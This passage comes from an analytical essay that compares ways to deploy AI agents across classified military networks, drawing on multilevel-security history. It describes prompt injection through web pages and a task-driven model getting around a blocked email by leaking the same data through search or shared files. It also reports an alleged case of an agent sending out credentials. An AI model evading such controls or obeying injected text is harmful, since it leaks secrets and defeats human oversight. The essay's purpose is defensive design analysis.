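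Verification may be easier, at least for the harness. Garby and colleagues' interpreter is short enough that proving its label checks correct is a realistic goal. But the harness runs on an operating system, and operating systems have grown. The trusted core of Multics occupied about 628 kilobytes in 1973, which people then considered very large. Karger and Schell cite an estimate of 1,767 kilobytes for the security module and example policy of SELinux, a version of Linux with mandatory access controls, excluding the rest of the kernel. A proof about the harness depends on everything beneath it working, and an attacker who breaks the operating system can ignore the harness's labels.

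### Applications that stopped working

Most programs needed changes before they could run on a multilevel system. If a program's label rose while it was running, it could lose write access to a file it already had open, and few programmers had planned for that. The high-water mark in ADEPT-50 had caused similar trouble from the 1960s on. Schaefer recalls that people saved files and then found that they could not reopen them, or that nobody else could.

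Agents differ somewhat here, because developers don't have decades of old harnesses to rewrite. They are still writing the harnesses and the tools that connect to them, so they can include labels from the start. Also, when the system denies access to a file, a conventional program may crash, but a language model can read the error message and look for another source or tell the user what it could not do.

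The Multics experience suggests that labels should be on by default in every copy, so that tool developers have to support them. If only defence customers turn labels on, most tools will reach those customers without support for labels, and the tools' output will have to default to the highest level.

Writing the policy will also take longer than vendors may expect. *Multilevel Security* describes how developers set up mandatory controls on Linux by watching a program for months to see which files it needs, writing rules that allow only those, and then dealing with bug reports for a year or so. This works for a web server because it does much the same thing every day. An agent may use the same ten tools in a different order for each request, so logs of its past activity are a weaker guide to what it will need next.

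Even a well-written policy will block some legitimate work, as SPA's integrity rule did. Developers can't fix this in a later version, as they could a compatibility bug, because the rule requires the system to block that work.

### Users who went around the controls

The Naval Research Laboratory studied a system for military email based on the Bell-LaPadula model. According to Lipner's summary, the system was almost unusable and also hard to use securely. Email is uncomfortably close to the analyst's task because it constantly mixes levels. People read a message at one level, quote from it and reply to someone at another.

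Schaefer could not persuade the security centre's director, or most of its office chiefs, to use any commercial product on the centre's list, including the Multics system that the centre ran. *Multilevel Security* adds that most governments' security agencies could not resist users' demands for ordinary software such as Microsoft Office, which did not run on multilevel systems.

There is no obvious reason agents would be different. If the labelled agent refuses half of an analyst's requests and a system high agent refuses none, she will use the system high one and retype what she needs. Strict checks can therefore make leaks more likely by pushing work to places without checks. The main remedy is to make the labelled agent refuse less often, for example by keeping its label low.

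Agents add the possibility that the software itself may look for a way around security controls. Schaefer describes an experimental computer in the 1960s that gave faster service to programs that regularly printed something. Users filled their programs with pointless output to stay in the fast queue. When the operators added rules against this, a few users modified the scheduler while the system was running. They meant no harm and just wanted to finish their work. Training a model to complete tasks creates a similar pressure. If an email is blocked, the model might try to send the same information through a web search or a shared file, even with no attacker involved. The harness should therefore check every outgoing path against the same label and report repeated refusals to a person.

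### Evaluations slower than the hardware

Schaefer puts much of the blame on the evaluations. The Orange Book's wording was vaguer than its authors had realised, and they often disagreed about what a term meant. The evaluators therefore wrote formal interpretations, which served as a kind of case law. An interpretation could take weeks, months or years. New interpretations tended to add requirements, so the standard grew while vendors were trying to meet it. A vendor waiting for a decision might have to choose an architecture without knowing whether the evaluators would accept it, and a wrong guess was expensive.

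The evaluators were often recent graduates, and vendors complained that they had less experience than the engineers whose work they were judging. Legal concerns also limited how much advice the evaluators could give. Lipner, writing from the vendors' side, reports that evaluators demanded design documents even at C2 and B1, where the Orange Book required very little. Vendors wrote these documents to satisfy the evaluators, and their own developers did not use them.

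By the time a product received its rating, customers could usually buy a version several releases newer. Some vendors cancelled projects because the hardware had become obsolete. The centre created a programme that let vendors update products in the lower classes without starting again, but while Schaefer was there, the centre could not agree on how to do this for classes B2 and above.

Language models change faster than 1980s hardware did. If an evaluation took two years and a developer released a new model every four months, the evaluated model would be six versions behind when it received its rating. An agency would have to choose between an outdated model and an unevaluated one, and staff would push hard for the newer one.

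An evaluation can remain valid when the model changes if it covers the harness and treats the model as an untrusted part that anyone may replace. For example, the proof by Garby and colleagues holds whatever the model writes, so a new model does not invalidate it. This is probably the strongest practical argument for keeping the model out of the trusted core. The approach does not help with a design like FlowSeal, where a language model decides which messages are safe.

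Harnesses change often too, as developers add tools and new kinds of memory. Modern proof tools can recheck a small program automatically after each change, which the evaluators of the 1980s could not do. But someone still has to decide whether the proved property is the right one, and those evaluators spent a lot of their time on that question.

Large projects could also lose their purpose while they were under way. *Multilevel Security* describes a ten-year, £500 million Royal Air Force logistics system with separate databases for Restricted and Secret stores. After the Cold War ended and classification rules became less strict, almost all the remaining Secret information, such as manuals for nuclear bombs, no longer changed. To save money, the air force put this information on a CD and locked it in a safe.

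### Too few buyers

Lipner mainly blames weak demand. In his account, the government was too small a customer to change how vendors built their products, and commercial customers did not want mandatory controls. IBM built a B2 version of Xenix, a Unix system for personal computers, and then gave it to a security consulting company instead of continuing to sell it. MacKenzie and Pottinger also conclude that the market undercut efforts to produce highly secure systems. In 1967, Bernard Peters of NSA had estimated that a properly designed operating system would probably cost at most 10% more than a minimally acceptable one, but his estimate covered design and left out evaluation and lost sales.

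Schaefer's explanation and Lipner's are compatible, because unpredictable evaluations raised vendors' expected costs while weak demand lowered their expected sales. The two disagree more about whether the goal was worthwhile. Lipner calls mandatory security and its formal models blind alleys, and points out that by the late 1990s, evaluated products fared no better against attackers than others. Schaefer still thinks the Orange Book was better than the standards that replaced it. Lipner's evidence does not settle this. Nearly all the products that attackers were testing came from the lower classes or from the later scheme, so their record shows little about how a B3 or A1 system would have done.

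The need for security is easier to show for agents than it was for multilevel systems. In the 1980s, more than one agency wanted to make the Orange Book optional because there was "no validated computer security threat". That objection does not apply to prompt injection, which researchers have demonstrated on widely used commercial products. A company whose agent reads customers' emails has the same reason as an intelligence agency to stop text in those emails from controlling the agent. This is why Google and Microsoft have developed label-tracking designs without a defence contract requiring them to.

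Companies mostly want integrity protection. *Multilevel Security* had already described this pattern by 2007, when Windows and Linux adopted mandatory controls mainly to limit the damage from a break-in, rather than to keep secrets at different levels apart. The default settings of FIDES in Microsoft's toolkit follow the same pattern. A company may also want to keep payroll data from most of its staff, but it is much less likely to pay for protection against covert channels or a proof about the design. Defence agencies can probably buy a harness with working labels, but they may have to pay for the stronger guarantees themselves.

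### Purchasing rules that pulled the wrong way

The government could have created demand for highly rated systems by requiring them, but a 1987 policy with the slogan "C2 by '92" required only C2 for systems that handled national security information. The number of completed C2 evaluations rose from 12 by 1990 to 32 by 1998. B1 evaluations rose from 4 to 28, although repeats exaggerate the increase, and in the same years the Defense Intelligence Agency was asking for labelled workstations. No vendor started a new system aimed at B2 or above. This fits the view that vendors built what customers required, but it can't show that they would have met a stricter requirement.

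When a purchaser did ask for a higher rating, procurement rules could block the request. Schaefer describes an Air Force request for a B2 operating system when Multics was the only one on the list. The procurement officer rejected the requirement as anticompetitive because only one product could meet it. A vendor that reached B2 first could therefore lose the sales its rating should have brought. Other customers demanded an A1 system for machines where everyone already had nearly all the necessary clearances, and one demanded A2, which did not exist. B1 would have been enough for many of them.

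Guards survived under a different arrangement, in which a unit that wants to connect two networks has to use an approved device. An agency could likewise bar agents from sending text to a lower level unless their harness had passed an evaluation. It would need at least two suppliers whose harnesses could pass, or a purchasing officer might object again. It would also have to resist granting waivers when a new model arrived in an unevaluated harness.

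## One agent on each network or one agent across networks

An agency that can't wait for an evaluated harness could keep the classification levels on separate networks and put an agent on each network. The US military already separates unclassified work on NIPRNet, Secret work on SIPRNet and Top Secret work on JWICS. With this separation, nobody has to trust a label check to tell Secret from Top Secret. But the analyst's three sources are on three networks, so no single agent can read them all.

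### Where the models run now

The Pentagon sorts cloud services by Impact Level (IL), which reflects how sensitive the data is and how much harm a failure would do. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) defines the levels up to Secret in DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025):

| Impact Level | Data it may hold | Usual connection for military users |
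|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public information and other unclassified data that needs little protection | The internet |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information, which laws or regulations restrict | NIPRNet |
| IL5 | More sensitive controlled information, and unclassified national security systems | NIPRNet |
| IL6 | Information classified up to Secret | SIPRNet |

DISA's guide doesn't cover work above Secret. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) describes IL7 as the level for Top Secret and other highly sensitive information.

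GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, operates at IL5. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and added approved versions of ChatGPT and Grok on August 31 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). According to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, more than 1.3 million people used the platform in its first five months and deployed hundreds of thousands of agents.

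On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to deploy AI at IL6 and IL7. It was unclear which of these companies already had authorisation for classified networks. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) reported that the dates and intended uses were also unclear.

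Anthropic was not among the eight, although it had been the only original GenAI.mil partner whose models were used in classified work. The Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk after a dispute over limits on military use. A federal judge ruled against the designation in August, but Vincent reported in September that the department was still preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

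Reports conflict on whether GenAI.mil itself has reached the classified networks. In July, Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, quoted the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer as saying the Pentagon was "looking at" taking the platform to higher classification levels. The same article cites a report that companies' tools on the platform already ran at IL6 and IL7. The officer's own words are better evidence than a secondhand report, so the move was probably still only planned in July.

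Army Cyber Command trained a team of AI agents in a sandbox and then let them work in the Army's part of the Defense Department's network, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). People check the agents' work, and the commander said that none had yet strayed. The department's network has classified and unclassified parts, and the article doesn't specify which the agents use.

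The closest public claim to an agent that works across networks may be Salesforce's marketing for its agent-building platform. Help Net Security's *Salesforce lets agencies train AI models within their own security boundaries* (2026) reports the company's claim that the platform connects data across older systems, clouds and "air-gapped enclaves", meaning networks with no connection to any other. Only a person or an approved device can carry data across an air gap, so this is not evidence that any agent reads two security levels at once.

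The Pentagon does not appear to have published which models and versions run on SIPRNet and JWICS, whether they act as agents or only answer questions, or whether any can read or write on more than one network.

### Four designs

An agency with several networks could arrange its agents in four ways:

- Isolated agents: each network has its own model, harness and data, and people carry anything that has to cross.
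- Upward copying: the agents are still isolated, but one-way links copy data from lower networks to higher ones.
- Coordinated instances: a harness runs a separate instance of the agent for each level and checks labels on everything that passes between them.
- An all-access agent: one agent reads every level into a single context window and writes to every level.

The table shows what happens to the analyst's press paragraph in each design.

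| Design | Who writes the press paragraph | From what | What the agency must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated agents | The agent on NIPRNet | The web page and the analyst's request | The gap between the networks, and the analyst |
| Upward copying | The agent on NIPRNet | The web page and the analyst's request | The one-way links, and the analyst |
| Coordinated instances | The Unclassified instance | The web page and an Unclassified request | The harness, the systems beneath it and the release tool |
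| All-access agent | The only agent | All three sources | The model, or whoever reviews everything it sends down |

### Isolated agents on system high networks

Isolated agents follow from the way agencies already run their networks. SIPRNet and JWICS are each roughly a large system high machine, since everyone on the network is cleared for its highest level. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* describes an IL6 cloud as a closed environment that connects only to SIPRNet. DISA also requires it to run on dedicated infrastructure separate from the provider's other systems. A company that offers the same model at IL5 and IL6 therefore has to run two copies. The May agreements thus lead to isolated agents unless someone links them.

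The analyst works at three terminals. An agent on NIPRNet reads the web page and writes the press paragraph. A second, on SIPRNet, drafts the coalition email from the logistics report. A third, on JWICS, reads the intercept and tells her about the planned attack. No software has to decide what may move to a less classified network, because only she knows what is on all three screens.

She can still leak the intercept through her requests. If she asks the NIPRNet agent for a paragraph that "doesn't mention Wednesday", the intercept has influenced an unclassified prompt, and someone who obtains the prompt may wonder why Wednesday matters. She could avoid this by writing the request before she reads the intercept, or by leaving the paragraph to a colleague who hasn't read it.

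### One-way links and the NRL Pump

Upward copying comes from replicated databases. In the 1980s and early 1990s, researchers, including a group at the Naval Research Laboratory, proposed giving each level its own database, which would also hold a copy of all lower-level data. With three levels, the system stores each Unclassified record three times, each Secret record twice and each Top Secret record once. A Top Secret user's queries stay inside the Top Secret database, so a Trojan horse can't use them to signal to a lower level.

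The simplest one-way link is a data diode, often an optical fibre with a transmitter at the low end and only a receiver at the high end. No light can travel back, so the link can't leak secrets to the low side. But the sender never learns whether a message arrived. If the link loses one message in a thousand, independently each time, sending everything twice reduces the loss to one in a million, but it doesn't help if the receiving computer is down for an hour.

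Myong Kang and Ira Moskowitz of NRL designed the Pump in 1993 to make such transfers reliable:

1. The low system sends a message to the Pump, which stores it in a buffer.
2. The Pump delivers the message to the high system and keeps its copy until the high system acknowledges receipt.
3. The Pump sends its own acknowledgement to the low system after a random delay. The average delay follows the high system's recent speed, so the low system slows down when the high one can't keep up.

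The Pump adds a random delay to limit covert channels. If it passed on the high system's acknowledgements directly, a Trojan horse there could send a 1 by replying quickly and a 0 by replying slowly. Averaging and randomness make this channel much slower, but they don't remove it.

With links like these, the JWICS agent can read all three of the analyst's sources and write her a full briefing. It can also search its own copy of the web, so no outside search engine sees the query. However, if it asks for a particular page about the port to be copied, the request goes to the low side and reveals the agent's interest. The low side therefore has to make scheduled copies of broad collections, many of which nobody on JWICS will read, and the copies will be somewhat out of date.

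The JWICS agent could also review the other agents' work. The links would copy the press paragraph and the coalition email up to JWICS, where the agent could compare them with the intercept and warn the analyst about any revealing sentence. It can't send a correction down, so she has to decide what to change. This fits a rule that a model may object to a release but not approve one.

One-way links protect secrets but not integrity. A malicious instruction on the web page goes up with the rest of the page. The JWICS agent can't send the intercept back over the link, but the instruction might make it falsify the briefing or delete files. Copied pages therefore need low integrity labels when they arrive.

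### Separation kernels and coordinated instances

Coordinated instances resemble a design Rushby proposed in 1981. He began with a system of separate computers joined by a few wires. To secure it, a designer needs to examine only the wires and the trusted devices that control what crosses them. A separation kernel is a small piece of software that provides the same arrangement on one computer. Each program runs as if it had a machine to itself and can communicate only through channels the designer has specified.

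Rushby's kernel needs no information about classification levels. Small trusted programs on the channels control what may pass, so exceptions to "no write down" are in a few visible places. Such a kernel can be short enough to verify. In 2013, researchers proved that the C code of seL4, a kernel of roughly 10,000 lines, prevents programs from influencing each other except through permitted channels. The proof doesn't cover timing.

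For the analyst's task, the harness could start three instances with these permissions:

```
U  instance:  web page                        -> press paragraph
S  instance:  web page, report                -> coalition email
TS instance:  web page, report, intercept     -> briefing for the analyst

Upward   (U -> S, U -> TS, S -> TS):  automatic
Downward (TS -> S, TS -> U, S -> U):  release tool only
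```

Her one request now has to reach all three instances, and the request is labeled too. If she types it in a Top Secret session and mentions the attack, a harness that splits it into three parts has to label every part Top Secret. She can instead write the shared request at Unclassified and add sensitive details only for the higher instances. A language model coordinating the work has the same limit, so it has to finish the work at lower levels before it reads the Top Secret briefing. However, keeping the Top Secret tools in one instance reduces label creep, according to simulations of agent networks.

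Rushby's kernel was meant to let security levels share a machine. DISA's requirement for dedicated infrastructure rules out such sharing between IL5 and IL6. A proof about an operating system kernel also gives little assurance about the separate processors and memory on which large models run. A realistic version would keep one set of hardware per network and use the harness to control the links between networks. That harness would be a cross-domain solution and need approval as one.

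The all-access agent needs none of these arrangements because it holds everything in one context window. As a result, both drafts become Top Secret, and text on the web page could influence them.

### What each design costs

| Cost | Isolated agents | Upward copying | Coordinated instances | All-access agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One set per network | One set per network, plus storage for the copies | One set per network under current rules | Possibly one set |
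| New models | Each network waits for its own | Each network waits for its own | Each network waits for its own | Everyone waits for approval at the highest level |
| Lessons learned at Top Secret | Stay there | Stay there | Stay there unless someone releases them | Reach all its work, but with a Top Secret label |
| Retyping | In both directions | Downward only | Little | Little |

Duplicated hardware is expensive partly because networks are busy at different times. Suppose each of three networks needs 100 processors in its busiest hour and 40 otherwise, and the busy hours never overlap. Separate networks need 300 processors in total, while a shared pool needs 180. Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*, reported that Oracle says it runs ten cloud regions for the US government and its customers, from IL2 up to Top Secret and special access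 programs. A shared pool would save money but bring back the covert channels of shared hardware.

The delay in getting new models is easiest to see on the unclassified network. Edwards dates OpenAI's agreement to bring ChatGPT to GenAI.mil to early February 2026. In June, OpenAI expected it to start in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It opened on August 31 after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). That was nearly seven months after the agreement, though contract work may explain part of the delay and later updates may be faster. No comparable figure for IL6 or IL7 seems to be public.

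Higher networks need not fall much further behind. DISA expects an IL6 service's infrastructure to match or closely copy the company's commercial infrastructure, so some of the testing might carry over. The Pentagon is also piloting agents that do part of the approval paperwork, according to Edwards.

A less visible drawback of separate agents is that they can't pass lessons down to less classified networks. Suppose the JWICS agent discovers that a shipping database gives arrival times in the wrong time zone and saves this in a Top Secret note. The fact is harmless, but the other agents will keep making the mistake until someone gets the note downgraded or finds the error again. If developers instead train the JWICS model on such sessions, its weights become Top Secret too. Lessons learned on NIPRNet can move up freely, so it makes sense to do as much training and debugging there as possible.

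Retyping costs accuracy as well as time. If the analyst copies 200 eight-digit grid references from one screen to another and mistypes one digit in a thousand, the chance of at least one error is

$$1 - 0.999^{1600} \approx 80\%$$

Retyping downward is also a release that no guard checks and no log records.

### One compromised agent on one network

An attacker who takes over an agent confined to one network gets only that network's data. A WIRED investigation from October 2026 provides an example, if its unnamed sources are right. According to The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says*, an Accenture contractor connected a personal Claude Code account to a NIPRNet system that several intelligence agencies use. The agent had administrative access for about two months and appears to have sent login credentials, passwords and a map of NIPRNet to an outside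 website. Accenture says an investigation found the allegations without merit. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* notes that SIPRNet and JWICS are air-gapped and that there is no evidence of access to either. An agent with the same freedom and access to every network could have sent Top Secret files too.

Supporters of cross-domain agents can answer that air gaps don't fully isolate networks. In 2008, malware from a flash drive spread on both classified and unclassified US military networks. Developers also often test tools on the unclassified NIPRNet before installing them on the classified SIPRNet or JWICS. Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, told WIRED that code could behave normally on NIPRNet and then do something malicious on SIPRNet. If every network runs the same model, any flaw hidden in its weights is also on every network.

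Malicious code on SIPRNet can do damage there, but the air gap makes it harder to get secrets out. Using different suppliers on different networks would reduce the risk of a shared flaw. The Pentagon already wants several suppliers, though its stated reason is to avoid depending on one company.

An agent confined to one network can still have access to an enormous amount of information. Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, copied about 250,000 diplomatic cables from SIPRNet in 2010 without crossing any boundary between levels. An agent with her access could have read them much faster. Each network therefore still needs compartments and need-to-know checks, even when it is isolated from the others.

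### Speed, combined sources and coalitions

The first argument for letting an agent cross classification levels is speed. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes the speed the military wants, but nobody can carry files between three networks in seconds. A faster model makes little difference if every question waits for an analyst to copy data from one terminal to another.

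But releasing the answer takes much of that time. Suppose an analyst needs 30 minutes to read the material and a reviewer needs 20 to approve the email. An agent that reads everything in ten seconds cuts the total from 50 minutes to about 20. The JWICS agent with upward copying can read just as fast, so an all-access agent is faster only if the agency lets it skip the review. In any of the designs, a guard can automatically approve messages in a fixed format.

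An agent can also save a lot of time without access to every classification level. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports that an agent built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. The figure comes from the developers, and nothing in the article suggests that the agent had to cross networks to achieve it.

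Some questions need sources from several levels. For example, the Pentagon is looking for AI tools that track space and missile threats using many kinds of data, including classified intelligence reports, according to ExecutiveGov. Copying data upward works when one network's label dominates the labels of all the sources. It doesn't help when the sources come from separate compartments, such as Subs and Planes, because the agency then needs an agent at the join of their labels, which covers both compartments.

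An agent that reads more sources will produce more compilations that few people are allowed to see. A Broadcom executive quoted by MeriTalk gave the example of a system that uses maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment plans to predict which units will have trouble in the next 60 days.

The most serious drawback of separation is that the lower agents may lack information they need. In the analyst's case, the SIPRNet agent has no information about the attack, so it may write an email confirming that fuel will reach the port on Wednesday. The email leaks nothing, but anyone who acts on it could be killed. An all-access agent might move the delivery to Thursday, which would protect the coalition staff but also give them an unapproved clue to the intercept. In every design, the safe course is for someone with authority to approve a warning such as "avoid the port on Wednesday". The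 agency should focus on making that approval fast, for instance by having the JWICS agent propose the warning as soon as it reads the intercept.

Separate networks scale worst in coalition work. With five partner countries, there are 31 possible groups to share with, from a single partner to all five, and an agency can't build a network for each. Most of those groups will never exist, but even six or seven networks are a lot to maintain, and officers will have to retype more as the number of groups grows.

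A label-enforcing harness looks more attractive between coalition groups than between JWICS and the internet. If it mixes up two groups at the Secret level, a Secret report reaches an ally who is cleared for Secret but should not have seen it. This can still be a serious breach, since one ally may have weaker security than another, but it exposes much less than sending a Top Secret intercept to a press office. An agency could therefore try coordinated instances between coalition groups first and keep the air gap around its most sensitive network.
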